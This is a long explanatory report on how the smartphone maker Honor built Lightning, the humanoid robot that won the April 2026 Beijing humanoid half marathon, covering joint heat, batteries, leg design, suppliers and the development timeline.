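# Honor's Lightning: How a Smartphone Maker Built the Robot That Won the 2026 Beijing Half Marathon

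## The robot, the race, and why 21 kilometres is hard for a humanoid

Lightning (闪电 in Chinese) is a two-legged racing robot from Honor, a Chinese company that mainly makes smartphones. Honor's international site lists it as HONOR Robotics D1. On 19 April 2026 it won the humanoid half marathon in Beijing E-Town, a technology district in the south of the city, steering itself along the 21.1 km course in 50 minutes 26 seconds. Jacob Kiplimo of Uganda had set the human world record of 57 minutes 20 seconds in Lisbon a month earlier, according to Smithsonian magazine's *A Humanoid Robot Just Beat the Human World Record* (2026). Lightning averaged about 7 metres a second, or 25 km/h, compared with less than 8 km/h for the previous year's winning robot.

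### How an electric humanoid moves

An electric humanoid has a motor at every joint it can move. The motor usually sits in a joint module, or actuator, which also houses a gearbox, sensors and the drive electronics. Current flowing through the motor's copper windings produces torque, or turning force, measured in newton-metres (N·m). One newton-metre is roughly the torque a 100-gram weight exerts at the end of a one-metre arm. Doubling the current roughly doubles the torque.

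Small electric motors spin fast but produce little torque, so a robot's knee needs a gearbox to trade speed for torque. With a ratio of 10 to 1, the joint turns at a tenth of the motor's speed and, friction aside, with ten times its torque. But the motor then reaches its top speed while the joint is still moving slowly, which is a serious drawback in a running leg. The spinning part of the motor also resists changes of speed. Sunbeam (2025), in *Human-Level Actuation for Humanoids*, notes that this resistance, as it appears at the joint, grows with the square of the gear ratio, so doubling the ratio quadruples the inertia the motor adds to a leg that has to reverse direction several times a second.

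A controller tells the joints what to do. Inami, Sato and colleagues (2026) describe one in detail in *Autonomous Track Racing with a Commercially Available Humanoid*. They raced a G1, a 35 kg humanoid that the Chinese company Unitree sells to the public, at a Beijing competition in August 2026. Fifty times a second, a program on the robot took in the recent joint readings and the desired speed, and set a target angle for each of 29 joints. The onboard computer then filled in the gaps between targets to send 1,000 commands a second. Each joint behaved a little like a spring, because the motor turned it back harder the further it was from its target angle. The program also directly commanded some of the torque at the knees and at the hip joints that swing the thighs forward and back. The team trained the program in simulation by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error.

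The resulting pattern of leg movements, which repeats every stride, is called the gait. A walking robot always has at least one foot on the ground, while a running robot has a flight phase in each step, when both feet are in the air.

Manufacturers often quote peak torque, the most a joint module can give for a short time. Continuous torque is the amount it can give indefinitely, because at that level heat leaves the motor as fast as the windings produce it and the temperature settles at a safe value. *RAIPAL* (2026), a paper on a humanoid arm, tested its predicted continuous ratings by driving each joint at that torque in a 20 °C room and recording the temperatures over time. Heat in the windings rises with the square of the current, so a module whose peak torque is three times its continuous torque produces, at its peak, nine times the heat it can get rid of. Sunbeam complains that the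 industry's peak figures are of little use to a buyer judging sustained work unless they come with a duration, a joint position and a speed. They are even less useful for judging whether a robot can run a half marathon.

### What a long run does to the machine

Heat is the problem that most often ends a run early. It is linked to speed through the mechanics of running, which the roboticist Avik De (2026) explains in *Honor's humanoid ran the fastest half-marathon*. In the flight phase, the body is in free fall. During the short time a foot is on the ground, the leg has to push hard enough to reverse that fall, mostly using the knee motor, while the hip motor swings the other leg forward. To run faster, a robot has to shorten each foot's time on the ground, lengthen its stride, or both. Shortening the ground time takes more knee torque, and lengthening the stride takes more torque and power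 at the hip.

Over a whole stride, the average upward force on the robot must equal its weight. If the robot spends half its time in the air, its legs must push with twice its weight, on average, during the other half. With the knee at the same bend, that means twice the torque and four times the heat for half of the time, or twice the heat overall, compared with always keeping a foot on the ground. Swinging the legs takes additional energy.

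De uses a measure called the motor constant, which is the torque a motor produces divided by the square root of the heat it gives off. With a higher gear ratio, a motor needs to produce less torque for the same torque at the joint, so it stays cooler. The lower-leg motors of the Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot, have an extra gear stage of about 1.9 to 1. In the thermal model that *From Temperature-Limited to Battery-Limited Legged Locomotion* (Ségas, Opra and colleagues, 2026) fitted to the robot, this stage cuts the winding heat for a given joint torque by a factor of nearly four.

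A single hot joint can stop a robot, so the average temperature of its motors is a poor guide to how long it will last. Ségas and colleagues loaded a Go2 with 5 kg and walked it at 1 m/s. Under an ordinary learned controller, one of its twelve motors reached the shutdown temperature of about 86 °C after 19 minutes and 1.1 km. With a controller they trained to lower and spread the heat, the same type of robot walked for 174 minutes and 10 km, in a slightly warmer room, until the battery ran down. A robot's endurance therefore depends on its gait as well as its motors and cooling, which makes it harder for outsiders to tell why a particular machine lasted.

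Most robots prevent heat damage through thermal derating, an automatic cut in motor power when a part gets too hot. This slows an industrial arm, but it can make a running humanoid fall because the leg suddenly lacks the torque to hold the body up. When Inami and colleagues first ran their G1, the built-in protection stopped the motors after about 50 metres and the robot fell. They added plates to carry heat out of the motors and penalised torque during training. They also wrote a gentler limit, which lowered the robot's permitted speed toward 2 m/s over four seconds when the transistors that switch the motor current exceeded 120 °C.

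With all this in place, the G1 finished a 1,500-metre race in 7 minutes 44 seconds, averaging 3.2 m/s. Its hottest transistors started at 53 °C and reached 119 °C just before the end, one degree short of the limit. Lightning ran at more than twice that speed for six and a half times as long. The comparison is loose because the G1 is a smaller, general-purpose machine, but it gives an idea of how far an off-the-shelf humanoid is from running a half marathon at world-record pace.

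A motor also produces more heat for the same torque as it gets hotter. Its magnets weaken, so it needs more current, and the resistance of its windings rises, so the same current makes more heat. Eventually the motor has no torque to spare, and the robot can no longer push on the ground hard enough, or at the right moments, to stay upright. *Breaking speed scaling in quadrupedal robots via Huygens' coupled-pendulum dynamics* (2026) reports on a four-legged robot that held more than 10 m/s on a treadmill for 86 seconds, while its most heavily loaded hip warmed by about 1.8 °C per second, or about 155 °C in total.

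The battery is the next constraint. It has to power the electronics, move the body, and cover the energy lost as heat in the motor windings. Braking joints return some of the energy spent on movement. A bigger battery stores more energy, but its extra weight makes the motors run hotter. If a robot becomes 10% heavier and keeps the same gait, its legs need about 10% more torque and its motors give off about 21% more heat. A robot can stop to change its battery, as the rules of the first Beijing race allowed, but the stop adds to its time.

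The robot must also withstand repeated impacts. If it covered two metres with every step, it would land more than 10,000 times in a half marathon, each time with a force well above its own weight. At each landing the foot stops almost at once while the motor, on the other side of the gearbox, is still turning, and the gear teeth take the load. *Humanoid Factors* (2026), a paper on design principles for humanoids, lists worn joints, fatigued cables and failing seals among the limits on how long a humanoid can work. Inami and colleagues chose a camera with an Ethernet connection because the vibration of running could interrupt a USB one.

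The last difficulty is balance. While both feet are in the air, a robot has nothing to push against, so no motor command can change the path of its centre of mass until it lands. The controller can only position the leg well for that landing, and any error in one step carries over into the next.

The flight phase also makes the robot's estimate of its own motion less reliable. Legged robots commonly estimate their speed by assuming that the foot on the ground stays still and calculating how the body moves relative to it. On the G1, the built-in estimate briefly reversed direction in every running step and showed the robot advancing at only about 1 m/s. Inami and colleagues suspect that the software kept treating a foot as if it were on the ground after it had lifted off. They wrote a replacement that determines contact from each foot's height and relies on motion sensors while the robot is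 in the air.

### The first race, April 2025

All of these problems were visible on 19 April 2025, when Beijing E-Town held what the organisers billed as the world's first half marathon for humanoids. The robots ran in their own lane beside some 12,000 human runners. Twenty-one robots started and six finished, according to Asia Times and most other outlets. Bloomberg's report, published in Fortune as *China's first robot marathon runners trip, emit smoke, fall apart* (2025), counts only the four that finished within the four-hour limit, so late arrivals probably explain the difference.

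The rules were forgiving. Each robot could have three assistants, and its operator could steer it by wired or wireless remote control. Teams could change batteries during the race, and could substitute another robot if they took a time penalty. Most operators ran alongside with joysticks, and some robots were on leashes.

Tiangong Ultra won in 2 hours 40 minutes 42 seconds. The robot was about 1.8 metres tall and came from the Beijing Humanoid Robot Innovation Center, a state-backed developer also called X-Humanoid. Its team said it had kept to 7 or 8 km/h, against a top speed of 12 km/h (Beijing Municipal Government, *World's First Humanoid Robot Half Marathon Kicks off in Beijing*, 2025). It navigated by following a man who ran ahead with a signalling device on his lower back. Tiangong Ultra was the only robot to beat the cutoff of 3 hours 10 minutes for human runners, according to iRunFar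 (2025). The runner-up, the much smaller N2 from the start-up Noetix Robotics, took 3 hours 37 minutes.

Even the winning robot fell once because of a battery failure, and its crew changed the battery three times, or about once every 5 km, Tang Jian, X-Humanoid's chief technology officer, told reporters. According to Tang's account in Asia Times, his team spent seven to eight months making the robot lighter, improving the way it shed heat, and adding cushioning to protect the soles and joint modules. They also lengthened its legs, which Tang called the most important change for speed.

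The press described what stopped only some of the other fifteen robots. A Unitree G1 fell at the starting line; Unitree replied that a customer had entered it without using the company's running software. A robot named Huan Huan collapsed soon after the start and scattered its body armour on the track. Another, which looked like a giant from a Japanese cartoon and had fans attached to its arms, lost control and hit the barrier. One robot's head came off. Little Giant, a student-built machine 75 centimetres tall, paused with smoke coming from its head, though its team had never meant it to go beyond the first three miles. *70% of humanoids fail to finish world's first humanoid half-marathon* (Ngo, 2025) also reports battery failures, detached limbs, and crews spraying water on their robots to cool them.

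Most of the robots did not last beyond the first 15 minutes of the livestream, according to VICE. A robot that falls that early has usually lost its balance or broken something, so heat and flat batteries probably did not stop most of the field. Overheating and energy were problems for the robots that got further. Alan Fern, a robotics professor at Oregon State University, called the long distance "really a hardware robustness problem" in a remark to WIRED that ZME Science quotes. His own group sent a robot on a 5 km run in 2021, and it fell twice.

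### Where the facts about Lightning come from

Honor has published no technical paper on Lightning. When Inami and colleagues reviewed earlier work in November 2026, the only source they cited on Lightning was a magazine article by De, which covers the hardware but not how the robot steered itself.

Much of what follows therefore rests on what Honor's staff told reporters. Du Xiaodi, a test development engineer at Honor, said on race day that the robot had legs about 95 cm long and a liquid-cooling system developed largely in-house (PBS, 2026). The staff know the machine, but they also have a product to promote. Honor's suppliers know their own parts well, but they have reason to exaggerate their contribution because they gain from a link to a famous winner. Where the two accounts overlap, each can serve as a check on the other.

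Race footage is better evidence for visible things such as falls, gait and the help a robot got from its crew, but it cannot show a motor's temperature or the charge left in a battery. Outside experts such as De and Fern have no stake in Honor's sales. De has built running robots, but he based his analysis of Lightning on general physics and public figures and ran no tests on the robot. The measurements on the G1 and the Go2 are far more detailed than anything public about Lightning. They explain the difficulties Lightning faced but don't show how well Honor solved them.

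## April 2025 to April 2026: how Honor set up a robot team and found its parts

Honor, based in Shenzhen, began as a phone brand of Huawei, which sold it in 2020. It also makes laptops, tablets and watches. The company says it has more than 14,000 employees, over 70% of them in research and development, as well as 52,000 retail stores and more than 250 million active devices. *荣耀“闪电”连破五项世界纪录 马斯克转发关注* (Zeng, 2026) reports that a production line at Honor's plant in Shenzhen's Pingshan district completes a phone every 28.5 seconds. At that rate, the line would make about 3,000 phones a day if it ran nonstop. A company this large can pay for a robot team long before it sells any robots, and parts makers want its orders.

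### From job adverts to a first humanoid

Honor's robotics work officially began in April 2025, when, according to GadgetMatch's *HONOR announces entry to robotics development*, it set up a New Industry Incubation Department to work on AI agents, robots and other new kinds of device.

Honor's robotics department seems to have existed slightly before April 2025. OFweek's *Honor Shatters Robotics Speed Records* (2025) reports that Honor's recruitment site listed at least five of the department's laboratories in March 2025. Four covered embodied intelligence (AI that controls a physical body), data for training it, the security of interactions, and powertrains. The English text calls the fifth a "Bionic Ontology Research Lab", which is probably a mistranslation, because the Chinese word for ontology is also the usual word for a robot's body. The department was hiring joint designers, motion-control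 engineers and people to generate training data. In December 2024, an Honor subsidiary had also set up four companies whose registered business included selling robots. Although this was only a matter of registration, the "one year" in most accounts of Lightning leaves out some months of preparation.

In March 2025 Honor also announced a plan to spend $10 billion over five years on AI devices, including robots. That month it showed a humanoid at its stand at MWC, the phone industry's big trade fair in Barcelona. The robot may well have been another company's, since Honor was still using someone else's hardware two months later.

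Honor first spoke publicly about its robot ambitions on 28 May 2025. It said the new department would go further into robotics, including humanoids, as Bloomberg's *China's Honor developing humanoid robots in $10b AI plan* (2025) reported the next day. At a phone launch the same week, chief executive Li Jian showed a Unitree humanoid that had reached 4 m/s, which Honor called a record. GadgetMatch reported that Honor had written the running algorithm and trained it through Unitree's open software interface, and that it was now developing its own robots.

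That was a peak speed, and Honor did not say how far the robot ran at it. It was slightly faster than Tiangong Ultra's top speed and a little over half of Lightning's later average speed.

Honor approved the Lightning project in September 2025, seven months before the race. Li Zheng, a robot engineer at Honor, gave the date in an interview in the Securities Times's *11个月研发迭代、百米8.83秒打破人类纪录！拆解机器人“闪电”背后的中国智造密码*. Little is public about how the department spent the summer before that. Part of its work went into Yuanqizai, a smaller general-purpose humanoid that Honor showed at MWC in March 2026, less than two months before Lightning won in Beijing. The company was therefore developing two humanoids at once.

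### The team and its tests

Yan Bin, Honor's chief robot architect, led the development of both machines. *这个“机器人迷”长大后，主导研发了两款人形机器人* (Jia, 2026) describes him as a lifelong robot enthusiast who took motors apart and collected circuit boards as a child. He had designed the architecture of Honor's phones for a few years before joining the robot team when the company formed it in 2025. The profile comes from a press event that China's State Council held in July 2026 to present model workers, so it was likely to be flattering.

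Du Xiaodi, a test engineer on the team, spoke to reporters on race day. Li Zheng has given the most detailed account of how the team worked. Wang Ai, the chief strategy officer for embodied intelligence, speaks for the business side. Yan, Li and Wang do not give the team's size or budget in the published remarks cited here.

Yan's career and Honor's hiring together suggest that the robot team mixed phone engineers with robotics specialists. A recruitment notice from Honor, which Harvard's careers service posted, advertises for specialists in motor drives, joint design, robot perception and reinforcement learning for humanoids. Few people in a phone company would have done those jobs before.

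The best-known figure for the team's effort is 40,000 tests over 3,000 km. It comes from an AI-generated digest that accompanies Caixin's *Chinese-Built Robot Wins Beijing Half-Marathon* (2026). The digest does not define a test or separate Lightning from Honor's other robots. If the figures are right, the average test covered 75 metres, which Lightning would run in about 11 seconds at race speed. Most tests must therefore have been short runs, or bench tests of single parts that covered no distance.

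The total distance equals about 142 half marathons, or 120 hours of running at race pace. That is a lot of running for a new machine, though several robots could have shared it. The 40,000 tests average about 110 a day over a full year, or nearly 190 a day if they all took place after the project's approval in September.

Li told the Securities Times in September 2026 that the robot had fallen more than ten thousand times. He said this after four more months of work on the sprint version, and he was making a point about perseverance, so his number is a poor basis for calculating a failure rate. But frequent falls would fit with a programme of many short runs.

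Early in the project, a prototype's leg broke after 10 km, less than half the race distance. Li said the material of the knee joint could not withstand the repeated impacts. He said the shock at the knee was ten times the robot's weight. The force at landing can briefly be far higher than the leg's average push, but Honor has not published the measurement.

The team also saved time by testing designs on a computer. Li said the conventional method takes three months per design, because engineers have to draw a part, make the tooling, build a prototype and run it until something breaks. At that rate Honor would have had time for two rounds between approval and the race. Its engineers instead simulated the robot's materials under force, heat and electromagnetic fields, using a database of more than 1,000 materials from Honor's consumer products. Li said this cut the screening of designs from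 three months to three days. After screening, Honor still had to make the chosen parts and run them, and a prototype exposed the weak knee.

### Who made the parts

Accounts of Lightning's hardware mention three companies that grew by supplying phone makers. A Chinese trade column credited Lingyi iTech with 159 kinds of metal part and Lens Technology, best known for phone glass, with 132. Trade coverage also names AAC Technologies, which makes speakers and vibration motors for phones.

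The two counts are weak evidence of who developed the robot. They tally part types, so a small bracket and the housing of a knee joint each count as one, regardless of weight, cost or difficulty. More importantly, they do not separate parts that a supplier cut to Honor's drawings from parts that the supplier designed itself.

A customer could hire Lingyi iTech just to make metal parts or buy most of a robot from it. According to its annual report, *2025 年年度报告* (2026), Lingyi had revenue of 51.4 billion yuan and sells robot makers motors, reducers (the gearboxes in the joints), hands, joint modules and cooling modules. It also offers to develop and build complete robots for other brands. Lingyi won two gold medals and a bronze at the first World Humanoid Robot Games in August 2025.

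The report's summary of the robot business names no customers. In September 2026, Lingyi told investors that it had assembled thousands of sets of hardware or complete robots for several leading companies, but it did not name them, according to National Business Daily's *领益智造：已为多家头部具身智能企业完成数千套硬件/整机组装服务* (2026). Two months later, an investor asked it to identify a North American client. Lingyi replied that it has confidentiality agreements with all its customers and cannot give details, according to Caiwen's *合作的北美头部AI及机器人大厂是否可以披露客户名称？* (2026). The fact that Lingyi has not mentioned Honor is therefore not evidence against the trade column's count, but its general statements about robots don't confirm the count either.

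Lens is also in the robot business. In April 2026, National Business Daily ran a headline about its shipping robots in volume. As with Lingyi, this makes a role in Lightning plausible but doesn't show what that role was.

Honor's location helped as well. The Securities Times reports that in Shenzhen's Nanshan district everything needed to build a robot, from sensors and motors to final assembly, is within half an hour's drive. An executive at another robot company told the newspaper that having suppliers so close lets a firm make moulds and prototypes quickly and change hardware and software together. The same article counts more than 91,000 robot-related companies in the city, while Zeng gave a figure of 74,000 two weeks earlier, so the term seems to be loosely defined. But every robot company in Shenzhen has these suppliers nearby, so location cannot explain why Honor did better than the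 others there.

### What carried over from phones

Honor says it started quickly because making phones had already taught it much of what a robot needs. Zeng quotes Wang Ai crediting ten years of experience in the phone supply chain and listing power management, thermal design and precision parts among the skills that mattered. Wang added that Honor had to re-engineer what it knew rather than copy and paste it. Li similarly said that the methods carried over but the designs could not be reused as they were. The evidence is much better for some of these skills than for others.

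The most specific evidence concerns hinges and precision metal parts. A folding phone's hinge has to survive years of opening and closing. Li said that after the prototype's leg broke, Honor's materials specialists changed the metal's formula and applied what they had learned about making strong hinge metal resist impacts. They also shaped the parts in heavy presses of a kind used in aerospace. He said the metal in the joint modules is stamped using a process that Honor had developed to reduce hinge wear. Robots from the same programme later ran twice the distance at which the prototype had broken, which is consistent with his account. However, the account comes from one Honor engineer, in a newspaper series written to celebrate Chinese manufacturing, and no outside laboratory has published a test of the metal.

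Some of the hinge expertise may also belong to suppliers. Lingyi's annual report lists both a robot business and mass-produced titanium supports for folding screens. It does not say that Honor bought the supports, but it shows that a phone brand can get folding-screen parts and robot parts from the same firm.

Li traced Lightning's cooling to Honor's gaming laptops. The link is believable because both machines have to move heat out of a crowded case, but a gaming laptop gives off only a couple of hundred watts. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) report in *Humanoid robot beats human half marathon record in China race* that, according to one supplier, compact robot joints need custom cooling systems able to remove more than 2,000 watts. Yan's account also sounds more like research than reuse of existing technology. He told reporters that joints in sustained fast motion could easily exceed 100 °C,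 and that his team chose liquid cooling after several rounds of discussion and experiment. Laptop work probably gave Honor people who knew how to calculate and test heat flow, but it did not give them a finished cooling system.

The evidence that battery management came from Honor's phones is weaker. Wang mentions power management, Li includes batteries among the reusable technologies, and Caixin's digest lists two batteries that the crew could swap without shutting the robot down. None of them identifies a circuit, cell or piece of software that came from a phone. Phone makers know how to charge cells safely and estimate the remaining energy, but a running robot draws large bursts of current at every step, unlike anything a phone battery has to supply.

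Purchasing is the one advantage that outsiders confirm. Xu and colleagues report that larger manufacturers have mature supply networks and get more reliable components, while smaller ones struggle with consistency. Kang Yu, of the investment company Shoucheng Holdings, also saw Honor's supply chain as an advantage, according to Caixin. A supplier that hopes for phone orders has a reason to make Honor twenty copies of an unusual gear right away, while a start-up that wants the same gears has to wait its turn. No one has published Honor's delivery times or prices, so the size of the advantage is unknown.

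The Pingshan production line has little to do with Lightning, though several articles cite it as further proof of Honor's abilities. The line makes huge numbers of identical phones, while the robot team needed a few machines that it could change every week.

Other phone makers had similar skills, and some had started on robots earlier. OFweek lists Xiaomi's four-legged robots and its humanoid CyberOne, a four-legged robot from OPPO, a robotics laboratory that vivo announced in March 2025, and a running humanoid that Samsung showed in 2012. Experience with phones can explain why Honor learned quickly, but an explanation of the win must also include Honor's decision to spend its money and effort on a machine built to run.

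Building phones gives a company almost no experience with three things a running robot needs: powerful motors, durable reducers and force control. A phone's vibration motor weighs around a gram, while Lightning's joint modules have a peak torque of 400 N·m, according to Honor. Ordinary phones have no reducers, and a running robot's must survive thousands of landings. Phones also don't need force control, which a robot uses to push on the ground hard enough to stay up without bouncing out of balance.

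Honor could fill these gaps by hiring, borrowing and buying. It advertised for joint designers from March 2025 and later for motor-drive engineers. It could use Unitree's robot to practise running control before it had its own robot. Firms such as Lingyi sold motors and reducers, though whether Honor bought any is part of a larger dispute.

### Developed in-house, or put together from other firms' parts?

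Honor makes its broadest claim in its recruitment notice, where it says it achieved "full-stack self-development" in less than a year, from motors and other key components to the complete structure, and from control software to perception. On race day, Du was more modest about the cooling system, saying Honor had developed it largely in-house.

A newspaper commentary from Honor's home province supports both sides without addressing the apparent conflict. In *荣耀机器人连破世界纪录，见证广东机器人产业新跃升*, Yang (2026) first calls the joint modules fully self-developed, then credits precision manufacturers in the Pearl River Delta, the industrial region around Shenzhen, with developing and mass-producing many of the robot's core parts. Both statements can be true if Honor designed the module as a whole and other firms worked out how to make the parts inside it. In that case, "full-stack" would mean that Honor controlled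 the design at every level, which is a smaller achievement than inventing every part.

Shang Yangxing, chief executive of BridgeDP Robotics, attributed the win to hardware engineering and investment rather than a breakthrough, according to Caixin. His company develops motion systems for robots and is gaining customers as large firms enter the business, so he has a commercial reason to think that the hard problems lie elsewhere. His remark does not contradict Honor's claim, since a company can design its own motor using methods well known in the field.

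Kang went further and said that the barrier to making robot hardware is low. That is harder to believe of a humanoid that can run a half marathon at Lightning's pace than of one that walks around a trade fair. Tiangong Ultra also steered itself in April 2026, and its developer had more experience of this race than Honor, but it took 1 hour 15 minutes, about 25 minutes longer than Lightning. If good enough joints and cooling had been easy to buy, the gap should have been smaller, unless most of it came from the control software.

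Most likely, Honor designed the overall machine, set the requirements for its joints and cooling, and did the testing, while outside firms made most of the metal parts and developed some components themselves. Li's account of the broken knee suggests that Honor did real design work, as do the powertrain laboratory and the early search for joint designers. It is much less certain that Honor designed the motors and gears inside the modules, because the only public evidence for this is the company's own statements.

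Honor has not disclosed the motor model or the supplier of the reducers. It also has not published a parts list that separates its own designs from bought components, or said which of the reported suppliers worked from its drawings. An independent teardown of one joint could answer several of these questions.

Industry insiders told Xu and colleagues that advantages in hardware may be temporary, because supply chains mature and competition moves to the systems that coordinate perception, decisions and movement. If Lightning's crucial parts came from suppliers who are free to sell them to others, Honor's rivals can catch up by buying the same parts, but they would need much longer to copy a motor that only Honor knows how to make.

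### How unusual was one year?

Honor's pace looks less extraordinary compared with that of other Chinese robot makers. Unitree, founded in 2016, built four-legged robots for years before presenting its first full-size humanoid, the H1, in August 2023. But the centre behind Tiangong opened in November 2023 and showed a running humanoid in April 2024. Its engineers then spent seven to eight months preparing Tiangong Ultra for the first half marathon, about as long as Honor took from approving Lightning to winning the second.

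Honor also benefited from starting late. By 2025 it could buy a working humanoid to practise on, train it with established methods, and order parts from companies that already served other robot makers. Lightning had a narrower job than most humanoids, too, because it had to run fast along a road but not pick anything up.

Honor's robot was notably fast for how little time the company had spent developing it, but the field was improving quickly too. Tiangong Ultra cut its time by more than half in the twelve months between the two races.

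## Legs, frame and joint motors

According to Honor, the robot that won in April 2026 was 169 cm tall, with an effective leg length of 0.95 m and a peak joint torque of 400 N·m. Effective leg length covers the part of the leg that swings, from the hip's centre of rotation to the ground. The technology site 快科技 listed all three figures in August 2026, when it reported an Honor announcement about the robot's records. Honor was by then racing a sprint version with 1.05 m legs, so the announcement probably repeated the April specification.

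Du Xiaodi told the Associated Press on race day that the robot's legs were about 95 cm long. Humanoid.guide's *Honor humanoid robot wins Beijing half marathon in 50 minutes* reports that he told Reuters they were 90 to 95 cm, and the technology site Notebookcheck gives the same range. Du may have been rounding, or he may have had the running posture in mind. If the thigh and shin are equally long, bending the knee by 37 degrees reduces the hip-to-ground length of a 95 cm leg to 90 cm.

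Honor has not published the robot's weight, number of joints or frame materials. On its web page for the D1, Honor calls the robot powerful and long-lasting but gives no specifications.

The weights of other humanoids give a rough range for Lightning's. Oli, a general-purpose robot from the Chinese company LimX Dynamics, is 165 cm tall and weighs up to 55 kg with its battery. Xiaomi's *CyberOne* is 177 cm tall and weighs 52 kg. Bolt, a running humanoid from Zhejiang University and the company JingShi Technology, is 175 cm tall and weighs 75 kg, according to China Daily's *World's fastest humanoid robot unveiled, given Usain Bolt namesake* (2026). Bolt is the closest to Lightning in purpose. Most of the calculations below assume 50 kg, which may be too low.

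Oli has 31 motorised joints, but only 12 are in its legs. The other 19 move its arms, waist and neck, and a robot that only runs could manage without many of them. Yanran Ding, a roboticist at the University of Michigan, said in Scientific American's *A robot ran a half marathon faster than a human* (2026) that the fastest robots in the race have "huge hip and knee motors", a lean upper body, small arms, and light shins and feet. Ding was describing the leading robots in general and gave no measurements of Lightning.

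Honor also says that the robot's angular red shell is aerodynamic. Air resistance is a small part of the load at 7 m/s. An unstreamlined body with a frontal area of 0.45 square metres would meet about 13 newtons of drag, or less than 3% of the weight of a 50 kg robot. Overcoming that drag takes about 90 watts, so even a shell that cut it by a fifth would save less than 20 watts.

### The raised hip

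Gao Shiming, who heads robot perception in Honor's incubation department, told state television that the robot's design borrowed from the build of long-distance runners, according to IT之家's *荣耀机器人闪电百米跑出9秒32，打破人类记录* (2026). The business news site EqualOcean reports that the engineers shifted the robot's centres of rotation to make its legs 0.95 m long.

A hip's centre of rotation is the point around which the thigh swings. In a person it is the middle of the ball joint, and in a robot it lies on the axis of the motor that moves the thigh forward and back. If engineers move that axis up into the torso, the top of the thigh sits inside the body shell. This lengthens the part of the leg that swings without making the robot taller, though the legs may not look much longer from outside.

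Lightning's effective leg length is 56% of its height. In standard tables of human proportions, the hip joint is at about 53% of height, or 90 cm for a person 169 cm tall. Lightning's legs are therefore about 5 cm longer than those of a robot of the same height with ordinary human proportions.

If the leg swings through the same angle in the same time, the robot's speed is proportional to the leg's length. Shortening the leg from 0.95 m to 0.90 m would then reduce the speed from 6.97 m/s to 6.6 m/s, and the half marathon would take about 53 minutes 14 seconds. That is nearly three minutes slower, but still about four minutes faster than the human record.

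A longer leg works like a bigger wheel on a car. Each degree of hip rotation carries the robot further, so the joints can turn more slowly at a given speed. But the same push against the ground acts on a longer lever, so the joints need more torque to produce it, and a robot with weak motors would gain little from longer legs.

A high hip also leaves less room in the torso. Lightning has 74 cm above the hip axis, including the head, for its batteries, computer and most of its other equipment, and the hip motors may take up some of that. Honor could have made more room by building a taller robot, but a taller frame weighs more.

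Leg length explains little of the gap between Lightning and its rivals. Tiangong Ultra was about 1.8 m tall in 2025. With human proportions, its legs would have been about 95 cm long, the same as Lightning's, yet it finished some 25 minutes behind Lightning in 2026. Unitree's "Superman", a humanoid with 85 cm legs, reached 12.66 m/s in a company video, according to Yicai's *Unitree's 'Superman' Robot Smashes Human Record for Standing Vertical Jump* (2026). That peak speed is 80% faster than Lightning's average over its 50-minute race, on legs 10 cm shorter. With the same angle of swing, Superman's hips would have had to turn about twice as fast as Lightning's.

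### Step length and step rate

Lightning covered 21.0975 km in 3,026 seconds, an average of 6.97 m/s. Honor has not published the robot's step rate, but at four steps a second, each step would have to cover 1.74 m. Elite human distance runners take roughly three steps a second, so each step would be about two metres long at Jacob Kiplimo's record pace of 6.13 m/s.

These steps are much longer than the robot's legs because the body keeps moving forward while both feet are off the ground. Suppose the leg swings from 30 degrees in front of vertical to 30 degrees behind it while its foot is on the ground. With a 0.95 m leg, the body moves forward 0.95 m. At 6.97 m/s this takes 0.136 seconds, and the robot has to cover the rest of the step in the air. The table gives the results for three step rates.

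| Steps per second | Step length | Time in the air, per step | Average push while a foot is down | Landings in the race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.32 m | 0.20 s | 2.4 times the weight | 9,100 |
| 4 | 1.74 m | 0.11 s | 1.8 times the weight | 12,100 |
| 5 | 1.39 m | 0.06 s | 1.5 times the weight | 15,100 |

A slow, bounding gait needs a hard push from the knee, followed by a long flight. Quicker steps demand less from the knee, but the hip has to swing each leg forward more often. The best step rate for a robot depends on the strength of its knee and hip motors and the weight of its legs, so there is no reason for it to match the human rate. Counting Lightning's steps in a steady video of the race would show which row is closest.

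Gao put the robot's marathon speed at about 7 to 8 m/s, so it probably ran faster than its average for part of the course. At 8 m/s and four steps a second, each step would have to cover two metres.

### Light shins, light feet and the ankle

Where a leg's weight is matters more than how much the leg weighs. The moment of inertia, a swinging leg's resistance to changes of speed, grows with the square of the mass's distance from the hip. On a straight 0.95 m leg, a kilogram at the foot adds four times as much moment of inertia as a kilogram at the knee, and about 90 times as much as one 10 cm from the hip.

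Mass low on the leg adds a large load to the hip motor. If a straight leg swings smoothly back and forth through 60 degrees at two full cycles a second, or four steps a second, each kilogram at the foot adds about 75 N·m to the peak torque the hip has to supply. A kilogram at the knee adds about 19 N·m, and one 10 cm from the hip adds less than 1 N·m. At five steps a second, a kilogram at the foot adds about 117 N·m. Runners reduce this load by folding the knee as the leg comes forward, which brings the foot closer to the hip. A robot can do the same, but its knee motor then has to do the folding.

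For this reason, designers of fast legged robots usually mount the heavy motors high up. The knee motor can sit in the upper thigh and drive the joint through a belt or rod, and the ankle motors can sit just below the knee. Honor has not published a drawing of Lightning's leg, so the position of its motors is unknown.

Ding gave a different reason for light shins and feet: a runner loses energy each time a foot strikes the ground. The energy of the foot's motion relative to the road turns into heat, sound and vibration. If a foot lands at 3 m/s relative to the road, for example, each kilogram that stops with it loses 4.5 joules, or 18 watts per kilogram at four landings a second. The loss grows with the square of the landing speed, so a controller can reduce it by sweeping the foot backwards just before contact to match the speed of the road.

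By this estimate, the energy lost at impact is modest, and the torque needed to swing the leg is probably the stronger reason for a light foot. A light foot also reduces the shock to the knee and its gears, which matters over 12,000 landings.

The arms swing in opposition to the legs, which cancels much of the body's twisting. Swinging a leg forward twists the body in the opposite direction about its vertical axis, and during the flight phase the robot has no ground contact to stop the twist. Ding said the fastest robots' arms were just big enough for this balancing. Any further weight would only add to the load on the legs. At a push of 2.5 times the robot's weight and a lever arm of 0.2 m, each extra kilogram anywhere above the knee adds about 5 N·m to the torque the knee must supply.

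One outside guess, based on video, is that Honor also simplified the ankle. A humanoid ankle commonly has motors for both pitch, which points the toes up or down, and roll, which tilts the foot sideways. Oli's ankle, for instance, can pitch through 93 degrees and roll 25 degrees to either side. Leaving out the roll motor would save weight near the bottom of the leg, where extra weight makes the leg hardest to swing. However, the robot could not actively tilt its foot to match a sloping road, and it would depend more on its hips to position its feet for balance.

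That would be a sensible trade for a robot that only has to run along a road. But video is poor evidence for it, because a shell can hide a motor and viewers can miss a joint that barely moves during a run. Honor has neither confirmed nor denied the guess.

### The joint module and its 400 N·m

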